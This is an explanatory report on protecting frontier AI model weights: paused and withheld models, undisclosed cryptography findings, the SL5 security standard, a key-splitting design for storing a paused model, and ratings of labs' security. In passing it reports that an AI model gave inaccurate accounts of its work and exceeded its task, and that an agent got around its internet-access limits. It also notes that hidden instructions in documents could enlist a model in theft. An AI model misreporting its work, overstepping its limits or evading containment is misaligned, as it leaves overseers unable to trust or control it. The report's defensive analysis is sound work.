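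OpenAI says it quarantined the weights of the unreleased research model that was mainly responsible for the July attack. This is the closest any lab came in 2026 to announcing that it had locked away a stopped model. OpenAI didn't explain what the quarantine involves, who can lift it, or whether it covers the versions saved during training.

### Model 2 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two other models stayed unreleased in 2026 without a comparable halt. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 is one of them.

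Anthropic's staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, so its weights have to be on running servers rather than in cold storage. Anthropic's general controls presumably protect Model 2, though not against sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Anthropic has not published how many people can access its weights.

Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in those of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. The company therefore may not know exactly how much a thief would gain by stealing the model.

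OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September, about a month before it was due. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks alone, but in tests it gave less accurate accounts of what it had done and was more likely to go beyond the task it had been given. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

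OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but plans to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, using reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Its researchers are looking for the cause of the problems, which would be hard to do without running the shelved version. OpenAI has not said whether other staff use that version for daily work, or who can access its weights.

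In the same month, OpenAI halted training and other tool-using work on its most capable models after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company treats this as a separate case.

The two models face much the same risk of theft. Although they were kept from customers for different reasons, in each case the lab still needs the weights for its own research.

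### The undisclosed encryption findings

A lab can also hold back a discovery made by a model. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. The NSA and other US authorities added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

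Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had promptly reported the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose.

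The two companies did not disclose their methods, the exact dates of discovery or which cryptography was affected. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but gave no details of either step. Both now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Outsiders can't check the findings, but both the companies and a British official vouch for them. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

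The NSA had already asked the two labs to stop this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes this to people who spoke to the New York Times. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had made similar but more limited progress. He writes that the labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it.

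It is unclear whether all the labs paused. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the companies appear to confirm in their joint statement that they are still running encryption tests, because they argue that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Even if they are still testing, they may not have refused the NSA's request, since a small approved team could be doing the work.

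Two companies found weaknesses independently, which gives the labs' argument some support. But both were using unreleased models that other researchers don't have, so a rival might need considerably longer. The officials were concerned about theft, and a pause only partly addresses that. It keeps a thief from stealing the next result, such as a working attack, but it doesn't protect what the labs already know.

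### Why a finding may leak more easily than weights

A mathematical finding can be very small. Twenty pages of plain text take up about 60 kilobytes. With transfers limited to 1 megabyte a second, sending them would take less than a tenth of a second, while a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days. An expert might need to remember only the central idea.

Others can also make the same discovery without stealing anything. In July, Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview had helped to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that it published them because neither affected a system in use. One was against HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that experts had reviewed for more than two years. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that Mythos found this attack in 60 hours,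 for about $100,000, working with a researcher who did not specialise in that branch of mathematics.

The $10 million that RAND assumes for a standard state operation would pay for a hundred searches at that price. The withheld findings may have cost far more, and a state would first need a model as good as Mythos. But the state would at least know there was something to find. The labs and the government have also said that the post-quantum standards are safe, which unavoidably reveals roughly where not to look.

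More organisations also know the secret. The labs reported their findings to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another US government body, and Britain's cyber security agency knows enough about them to confirm that they are valid. According to two unnamed people cited in a Financial Times report, which Daily Sabah relays, Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, a security level that is not meant to stop attacks by states.

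A finding is in some ways easier to protect than a model. A dozen people can keep it to themselves, whereas a model that is used "heavily" has to be online. If VandeHei's account is right, a thief would also need a great deal of computing power to turn these weaknesses into a working attack. Defenders can make the finding mostly worthless by replacing the weak encryption, but they have no equivalent remedy for stolen weights. Replacing the encryption across the whole internet takes years, however, and comes too late for messages that foreign intelligence services have already recorded in the hope of reading them later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later", according to Proto Thema.

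### How long the pauses lasted

None of these pauses lasted long enough to test the long-term risk of theft. The release began 27 days after the announcement of the Astra hold, and parts of the work continued throughout. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. OpenAI didn't publish when it paused its largest run. If that pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it lasted 39 days.

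No theft of weights became public during those 39 days, but this is very weak evidence of good security. If thieves had a 2 percent chance of success each month, there would be no theft in 39 days about 97 percent of the time. Even at 10 percent a month, the figure would be about 87 percent. A lab with poor protection would therefore probably have had no theft in that period either.

GPT-6.1 Astra and Model 2 have been held back for longer, and they could eventually provide better evidence if outsiders learn how the labs store them and whether anyone has tried to steal them. Other models may have been on hold for longer still. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and keeps this largely secret, but he doesn't name the models or their developers.

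## What protection against the most capable states would require

No lab that held back models in 2026 claimed it could stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The most detailed public plan for stopping one is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force published in May 2026. It takes its name from the highest of RAND's security levels.

### Why the standard starts with the slowest work

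The Task Force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead it, with about 50 participants from AI labs, chip makers, data-centre operators and national security. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants US labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Labs need not work at SL5 now, but the buildings, chips and trained staff have to exist by the time a lab wants them.

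The first revision contains 43 controls. Each starts from an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, and most add instructions specific to AI. NIST has begun similar work. Its July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), examines threats and gaps in AI data centres and makes basic recommendations.

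The Task Force left out everything a lab could put in place quickly. A later, complete version will build on the US military's rules for cloud services that handle secret data, so a lab that met all 43 controls today would still not be at SL5. Some important details are also undecided, such as how fast data may leave the protected machines and whether those machines need their own rack, room or building.

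Chips and buildings come first because a lab cannot easily change them later. A chip maker has to build security features into a design before sending it to the factory, so a lab that wants those features in 2029 has to ask for them years earlier. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include in a data centre from the start, and sometimes impossible to add later. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that studied data-centre security for a year, warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" that nobody can upgrade to the necessary level. The Task Force thinks work has to start now for SL5 to be an option by 2028 or 2029.

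### Who may handle the weights

The standard sorts every job at a lab into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access up to custody of the weights. Two authorised people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve each operation on the weights. The lab enforces this with software or by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that someone who ignores the rule still cannot open the file. NIST suggests rotating these duties, which makes it harder for two people to conspire.

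Similar rules apply to the rooms that hold protected systems. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and only custodians may enter without an escort. A custodian must stay with a supplier's technician throughout the visit.

All staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive. From the third level upwards, employees must report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on outside work. A similar rule at Google did not stop Linwei Ding, so somebody also has to check what employees declare.

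A private company can vet its staff much less thoroughly than a government can. The Task Force says labs may need government help to vet people well enough for this threat, and it does not yet know how closely privacy laws in California and Illinois allow a lab to monitor its staff. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that many of its engineers, including some who cannot be replaced, are not US citizens.

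### Keys and confidential computing

Once a lab has encrypted its weights, a thief who copies them also needs the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a slip of paper, so no limit on outgoing data could stop it from leaving. The key therefore has to stay inside hardware that can use it without revealing it.

The weights also have to be readable while the model runs. With confidential computing, only the AI chip can read them, and the ordinary computer that controls the chip cannot. Under the standard, this works roughly as follows:

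1. The chip checks that its manufacturer signed its built-in software, and rejects anything unsigned.
2. It issues a signed report of what it is running, using an identity key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The system that holds the weights checks the report and sends them in encrypted form only if the chip is genuine and runs approved software.
4. The chip blocks the computer's access to its memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation.
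5. It encrypts the result before the computer can read that memory again.

An intruder who controls the computer then sees only encrypted data, and so does a cloud provider's administrator. The chips also encrypt what they send each other. An intruder could still run approved operations in an unusual order that leaks the weights piece by piece. The Task Force suggests that chips could accept only approved sequences, but it doesn't know whether this is practical for training and research.

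The loss of speed may be small. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* puts performance at 98 percent of normal, though NVIDIA sells the chips. A larger problem is that current products cannot withstand a sustained attack by a leading state, according to *AI Security Priorities*. They also mostly protect finished models while they run, though the data and partly trained models in a training run are just as sensitive.

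### A sealed module for the weights

The same paper proposes a stronger device, the secure weight module, which would store a model's weights and do all the computation inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. Confidential computing on ordinary chips depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Someone outside could do little more than send it a request and receive the model's answer.

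In a secure weight module, the lab would write the weights once into a separate part of the memory. Fixed circuits would carry them to the calculation but provide no path out of the module, and an independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. The enclosure would detect drilling or probing and erase the secrets inside. Banks already guard their cryptographic keys with sealed devices, but those contain fairly simple chips. A secure weight module would have to hold the equivalent of a full graphics processor, and a large model would need many modules.

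Specialist firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years from production. The paper suggests aiming to keep the loss of performance below 10 percent.

The module would not stop distillation. It might also be unsuitable for a model that a lab has paused in order to study. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives people needs to see the model's internal activity, and the module would return only answers.

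### Networks with almost no way out

The standard bans any connection between the internet and the network used for protected work. Within that network, the weights sit in separate "Weight Enclaves", which run only software that the lab has tested and signed. Programmers cannot write code interactively in the enclaves, but they can experiment more freely on the rest of the protected network, which has no access to the weights.

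Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. This protects the weights only if the model is much larger than the results that need to leave, so the standard calls for labs to process results inside and send out the minimum. An enclave cannot span several buildings, and no network may directly connect two enclaves, so a lab has to move models between them on encrypted drives. These restrictions are a serious obstacle for companies that train one model across several data centres, and the Task Force lists the problem as an open question.

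Incoming information is also dangerous, because a document or piece of code could contain hidden instructions that make a model help with a theft. New material therefore stays on separate machines until software has screened it, and people review anything suspicious. The Task Force concedes that the best available screening does not work well enough against sophisticated attackers.

It is also hard to sell access to a model that has no internet connection. Thiergart asked whether a lab could keep serving a model at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a partial answer by describing a purpose-built centre that runs finished models but does not train them. The centre uses data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction, so one channel carries requests in and another carries answers out. Engineers also prove mathematically that critical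 components do only what their specifications allow.

RAND says such centres could be built today with proven technology, though in 2024 it thought SL5 was still out of reach. The assessments differ partly because the new design is so restrictive, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. The restrictions would hurt a commercial service but matter much less for a model with no customers.

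### Buildings, suppliers and outside attackers

The standard puts protected systems in "Red Zones", rooms built like those where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and soundproofing keeps people outside from listening in. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. All equipment is wired, and microphones, cameras and wireless devices are forbidden. The $24 recorder from OpenAI's conference room would have broken these rules, but only a search would have found it.

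Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals that a skilled attacker can sometimes use to reconstruct data. Racks that hold the weights therefore need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The Task Force raises the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately vary these signals to communicate with someone outside.

A data centre that is secure against theft may still be easy to sabotage. Gladstone's report describes a possible attack costing as little as $20,000 that could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The details of the attack are secret, so outsiders cannot assess the claim. Such an attack would halt a lab's current work but would have little effect on a paused model in storage.

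Fourteen of the 43 controls deal with suppliers and purchased equipment. Labs have to pass their security requirements on to their suppliers' suppliers and inspect critical parts, for instance with X-rays. On every link between sites, they have to put two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They also have to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Sampling can reveal a faulty design but will probably miss tampering that affects only a few chips. If someone has tampered with 5 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the lab tests 100 at random, it has about a 5 percent chance of picking any of them.

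Outside teams then have to attack all of these defenses. According to *AI Security Priorities*, no commercial team can fully imitate a top-priority state operation. To compensate, the paper suggests giving testers advantages a state might have, such as an employee's password, entry to the building, knowledge of the system's design and access to the internal network. Labs would get a deadline for each repair, such as two weeks for the most urgent, and the testers would return to check the fix. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, so RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper.

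Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter, using flaws that are not yet public. These agencies know better than any company how state attackers work. But using such a flaw in a test risks exposing it, so they may hold back their most valuable ones.

### A design for storing a paused model

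The following design for a paused model combines elements of the SL5 standard and the other proposals above. No lab has announced such a scheme, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

To store the weights offline, the lab first finds every copy, including variants and versions saved during training. It encrypts two complete sets on drives with no network connection, stores each set in a guarded room at a different site and destroys all other copies. A fire at one site then cannot destroy the model, and someone who steals a drive cannot read the data.

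A lab can split a key among five people so that three of them must agree to use it, with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method treats the key as a number *s*, picks two random numbers *a* and *b*, and gives holder number *x* the share *s* + *ax* + *bx*². Any three shares determine *s*. If *s* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the first three holders receive 12, 21 and 34, and they recover the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Real systems use numbers of more than 70 digits and arithmetic with remainders, so that two shares are compatible with every possible key and reveal nothing about it.

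Requiring more holders makes a conspiracy harder, but it also makes the lab more likely to lock itself out. The table assumes that each holder independently has a 5 percent chance of being bribed or coerced during the pause and a 10 percent chance of dying, disappearing or losing their share.

| Holders needed | Chance that enough are corrupt to open the model | Chance that too few are left to open it |
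|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003 percent | 8 percent |
| 5 of 5 | Less than 0.0001 percent | 41 percent |

Requiring three of five key holders is a reasonable compromise, but the real risk of corruption is higher than the table suggests, because a state that bribes one holder will try the others too. Management could also pressure all five if they were employees. If only two of them work for the lab, its managers need at least one outsider to open the model. The three outsiders could rebuild the key without the lab, but they would still need access to the drives.

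Each holder keeps a share of the key on a tamper-resistant card. The key is rebuilt only inside a sealed device that reads the cards and decrypts the weights directly onto the research machines, so nobody ever sees the key.

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* proposes that people who audit AI models work in secure rooms like those where government staff read secret files. Visitors hand over their phones and can examine everything inside, but taking data out is very hard. For safety research on a paused model, the key holders would approve each project and its end date, and researchers would work in pairs while the system recorded every command. Any one person could stop a session, because NIST warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous in an emergency.

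A colleague reads all results before they leave the room. If at most 10 megabytes a day can leave, taking out a 2-terabyte model would take almost 550 years, or 34 years after sixteenfold compression. But researchers have to submit their experiments as tested and signed programs, as the SL5 standard requires inside an enclave, so an experiment they could try in an afternoon on an ordinary machine may take days.

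A lab would need to close a researcher's access as soon as they resign, or as soon as management decides to dismiss them and before they are told. If a key holder leaves, the lab would also need to re-encrypt the drives with a new key and issue new shares, because the old share would still work when combined with two others. A new key doesn't protect copies of the encrypted file made earlier, so the drives need guarding even though their contents are unreadable.

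The lab should write a rule for restarting work before any pause begins, because commercial pressure to restart will grow during the pause. Under this rule, a named committee of the board reads written evidence that the lab has fixed the problem behind the pause, then decides whether training or wider use may resume. The key holders, who don't sit on the committee, confirm that it has voted to resume and then release their shares of the key, so the model stays locked unless both groups act.

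| Threat | Effect of the design |
|---|---|
| Hacker on the internet | Stopped while the drives are offline; no direct route in during research |
| Theft of a drive | Stopped, unless the thief also gets three shares |
| One disloyal custodian or researcher | Stopped from copying the weights, but can remember what they saw |
| Three corrupt key holders | Slowed, since they still need a drive |
| Managers who want to restart quietly | Stopped, if an outsider has to agree |
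| Tampered chips in the research room | Partly stopped by inspections and the limit on outgoing data |
| A government that orders the lab to hand the model over | Not stopped |
| A copy that the lab overlooked, or that someone stole before the pause | Not stopped |
| Former staff who rebuild the model from memory | Not stopped |
| A rival that makes the same discoveries | Not stopped |

Former staff are the largest gap. The lab can lock up the training code, data and experiment records along with the weights, so that people who leave have only their memories to work from. That would slow them down, but it would not protect an idea simple enough to remember. The lab also has to limit who knows what early on, because restrictions introduced on the day of the pause would not erase what staff already know. In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND calls the challenge of protecting them "not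 intractable" and expects practical steps to reduce the risk substantially but not eliminate it.

### Money, time and lost research

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and run them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. The sum is huge for one lab but modest compared with the hundreds of billions a year that IAPS reports data-centre operators plan to invest.

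Nevo would start with small pilot centres that run models but don't train them. They could also take in a model that a lab finds to be critical only after training it, as OpenAI found with Astra. A pilot would be enough for a paused model, and it would cost far less than a training centre, though Nevo gives no price.

Some components could be ready before others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a team could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras into an enclosure that shows whether anyone has tampered with an AI chip. The enclosure would not necessarily prevent an attack. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for protecting against criminal groups and insiders, which a lab could introduce step by step within a year.

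| Goal | Estimated time | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 controls | 6 to 12 months | RAND |
| Enclosure that reveals tampering | 1 to 3 years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work | *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* |
| Tamper resistance against top states | 18 months to 4 years | Firms cited in *AI Security Priorities* |
| SL5 as an option for labs | 2028 or 2029, if work starts now | SL5 Task Force |
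| Switching to SL5 once everything is ready | 3 to 6 months | SL5 Task Force |

The last two estimates are targets the Task Force has set for itself, and they assume money and cooperation it does not control. Arnold (2025) writes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure facilities take years to build, while models advance within months. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

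Slower research is the least certain drawback of SL5. Thiergart expects that strict compartments like those in secret US programmes would reduce productivity prohibitively, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote site next to a data centre, but she gives no figures. If SL5 cut a lab's research speed by 20 percent, work that takes a rival 12 months would take the lab 15. For a paused model, only the safety research would slow down, which could prolong the pause but would not delay the lab's other projects.

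### Whether any defence can hold against a determined state

Some experts RAND consulted doubted that any system could stop a leading state. Such a state can buy or find software flaws that nobody else knows about, tamper with equipment before it reaches the lab, and threaten an employee's family. Spies have also crossed air gaps. RAND's list of possible attacks includes a military takeover of the building.

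Adding layers of security helps less if a single weakness can open all of them. An attacker with a 50 percent chance of getting through each of eight independent layers has about a 0.4 percent chance of getting through them all. But if there is also a 5 percent chance of a weakness that opens every layer, such as a corrupt administrator or a flawed chip used throughout, the attacker's overall chance is above 5 percent, however many layers the lab adds. This is why the standard calls for equipment from different manufacturers and for no single person to have full control.

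Thiergart said that labs could at least make attacks "a lot more expensive" for their adversaries, though she doesn't claim that SL5 would be impenetrable. Even the most capable states can mount only a handful of top-priority operations. If a lab could stop all lesser attacks, one of these states would have to give up another important target to attack the lab, and most other states could not attack it at all.

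Delaying a theft is useful too, particularly for a pause with a foreseeable end. If rivals will have a comparable model in 18 months, a defence that forces a thief to spend two years preparing protects the lab's whole lead, though it does less to prevent misuse. Thiergart makes a similar argument about containing AI systems. She doubts that any design could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but thinks strong containment could give people time to find a better solution.

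A more practical objection is that labs will never accept the isolation and the supply-chain rules, and will instead install something weaker and call it equivalent. A lab that wrongly believed it had reached SL5 could be more dangerous than one that knew it was at SL3, because it might train or keep a model that it otherwise would not have.

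## What outsiders can check: ratings, laws and the trend

No outside inspector appears to have published a full assessment of a frontier lab's defences, so a lab can claim almost any security level. The public has to rely on the labs' own documents, ratings from people who know the labs, and incidents that come to light. New laws require companies to document more, but mostly leave them to check their own systems.

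### The rating of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Summaries in other outlets do not identify the assessors or explain whether they inspected the companies' systems or only interviewed staff.

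Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, said much the same under her own name. She told the newspaper that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. It is unclear whether she reached this view independently or relied on the same assessments.

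ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports replies from Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company disputed the rating in them. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry had to cooperate. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

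Anthropic's public August risk report supports its rating. In it, the company conceded that it could not yet stop sophisticated insiders, so by its own account it misses part of SL3. OpenAI has published no comparable admission, so its rating depends more on the unnamed sources.

A lab can also be ahead of its overall rating in some areas and behind it in others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes, for example, that Anthropic lets staff devices run only approved software, a measure RAND places at SL4. A thief will look for the areas where a lab is behind.

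In August 2026, RAND published a list of 262 controls for SL3, covering 31 attack routes it considers highly feasible. The list could make such ratings more precise, because an assessor could state which of the controls a lab has. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many it has. Even a score of 250 out of 262 would need explaining, because the missing 12 might include requiring a second person to approve access to the weights.

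### Earlier judgements

Any comparison starts from RAND's finding in 2024 that its priority measures were not in wide use. That spring, Gladstone AI, the consultancy that later studied data-centre security, described its conversations with insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. The Washington Times (2024) reported that staff took laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work, and that some ran experiments with models on laptops without proper supervision. To protect its sources, Gladstone did not say which lab had which problem. The State Department, which had coordinated the study with the firm, said the findings did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind said it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

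In April 2025 Gladstone published a study concluding that all the leading data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Its researchers and former special forces soldiers who specialise in cyber espionage had visited one data centre, run by a large American technology company. That visit is the nearest thing to an independent inspection in the public record. TIME saw only a redacted version of the study.

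In a talk dated 30 May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 on RAND's scale and moving to SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might be starting on SL4 and that some labs were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2. If this happened at any lab she had in mind, her estimate for that lab was too high.

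The most systematic study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the written safety frameworks of twelve companies but did not examine their defences. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54 percent, so most could improve considerably by copying each other.

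Protection against model theft was only one part of what they scored, so 34 percent is not a security rating. They also warn that a company's practice can differ from its written policy. A lab with excellent security but a vague policy would score badly. The scores date from December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

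The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of how well companies had kept earlier voluntary promises. They had done best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varied across the industry. Some developers had committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

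| Date | Who judged | Verdict | Evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gladstone AI, in The Washington Times | Practices that would worry security professionals | Talks with unnamed insiders at several labs | No |
| April 2025 | Gladstone AI, in TIME | Leading AI data centres open to theft and sabotage | A visit to one site; interviews with officials and operators | Barely, because the public version has redactions |
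| May 2025 | Thiergart | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 | Her own contact with the companies | No |
| December 2025 | Stelling and colleagues | Median framework scores 18 percent | Twelve published frameworks | Yes, but only for what companies have written |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Uneven, possibly too weak against sophisticated attackers | Published research and company policies | Partly, through its references |
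| Mid-2026 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* | About SL3 | Company documents and known incidents | Partly |
| December 2026 | Financial Times, as Gupta relays it | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Unpublished assessments; two unnamed people; Rosen | No |

Readers can repeat only the study of frameworks, because it gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. The judgements about real defences come from people with better access, who can't show what they saw. Some also have a stake in the subject. Gladstone advises the government on AI security, and Thiergart was trying to get the industry to work on SL5. They may still be right, and Rosen and the anonymous assessors reached a similar result.

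In the 18 months between Thiergart's talk and the Financial Times article, the estimate for the leading labs rose by less than one level. Security may have improved slowly, but it may also not have improved at all, because different people made the estimates by different methods, and "getting solidly to SL3" is hard to distinguish from "just below SL3".

### Google, Meta and xAI

The December rating covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. No one appears to have published a rating of Google, Meta or xAI by name on RAND's scale, so the best evidence about their security is their promises and their known failures.

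Thiergart said in her talk that Google has a reputation as one of the leaders in security, then gave the Ding case as a counterexample. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, but it recommends these levels for the industry and does not describe the lab's own defences. The Washington Times reports that in 2023 Google DeepMind told members of the US House of Representatives it was rethinking how it published research because of how China might use it. This is a step towards protecting know-how, which a rating of weight security would not measure.

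Meta published the weights of its Llama models, up to and including Llama 4, so for years it had less reason to guard its finished models. But security matters for any model it decides to withhold. In its February 2025 framework, Meta said that if a model crossed its highest risk threshold, it would stop developing it, let only a small number of experts use it, and protect it against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Since a company earns nothing from a model it has stopped working on, almost any expensive protection could seem commercially impracticable.

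xAI's framework of August 2025 aims at security good enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state. Taken at face value this is close to SL3, except for insiders, and xAI's own lawsuits allege that two of its engineers walked off with confidential files. Thiergart said that some frontier labs were at "a much lower security point" than the rest, but did not name them. Edouard Harris of Gladstone told The Washington Times that security was "far lower" at labs smaller than giants such as Google and Microsoft.

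### No confirmed theft of weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of a model's weights up to December 2025, and none appears to have become public in the year since. The accounts in the Financial Times article describe weak defences but no theft.

Some reports come close to describing a theft of model weights. Gladstone told TIME it had learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. It did not name the company or say what was taken, which could have been weights, chip designs or something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions other break-ins at leading AI companies, such as one into Microsoft's email systems. American labs also accuse Chinese firms of stealing their models, but they usually mean distillation, which involves collecting a model's answers rather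 than taking its weights. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

The absence of publicly known thefts is good evidence that no criminal group has stolen a frontier model and tried to profit from it, but poor evidence about states. Suppose that three thefts had happened. Criminals would probably try to sell the file, publish it or demand a ransom, so each theft might have an 80 percent chance of becoming known. The chance that all three stayed secret would then be 0.2^3, or less than 1 percent. An intelligence service would keep quiet, so each theft might have only a 10 percent chance of becoming known, and the chance that all three stayed secret would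 be about 73 percent. These percentages are assumptions, but the gap between the two results is so wide that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

A lab can easily make the mistake of assuming that its models haven't been stolen because no copy has appeared in public. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that a security official at one lab was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own had appeared. But a state that stole a model to find software flaws would have no reason to release it or enter it in public rankings.

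The public record also lags behind events. OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year, so a theft in 2026 might not be known until 2027 or later. Confirming a theft also usually requires the victim's cooperation. A lab preparing a stock market listing would have a strong reason not to confirm one until it was certain, and it might never be certain.

### More controls, stronger attackers

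Whether security is improving depends on how it is measured. One measure is the number of controls a lab has now compared with before, and another is whether attackers find it harder to get in.

The leading labs have improved if measured by the number of controls they have. If their own accounts are true, OpenAI and Anthropic have given fewer people access, tightened their networks and moved hundreds of engineers to security work. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic went further and postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the company wanted time to strengthen the safeguards around its weights and to better align its models with human values, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company whose American competitors are often within a few months of it.

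According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. It is replacing some outside software with its own, which makes sense after Cathedral got in through a supplier's product. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

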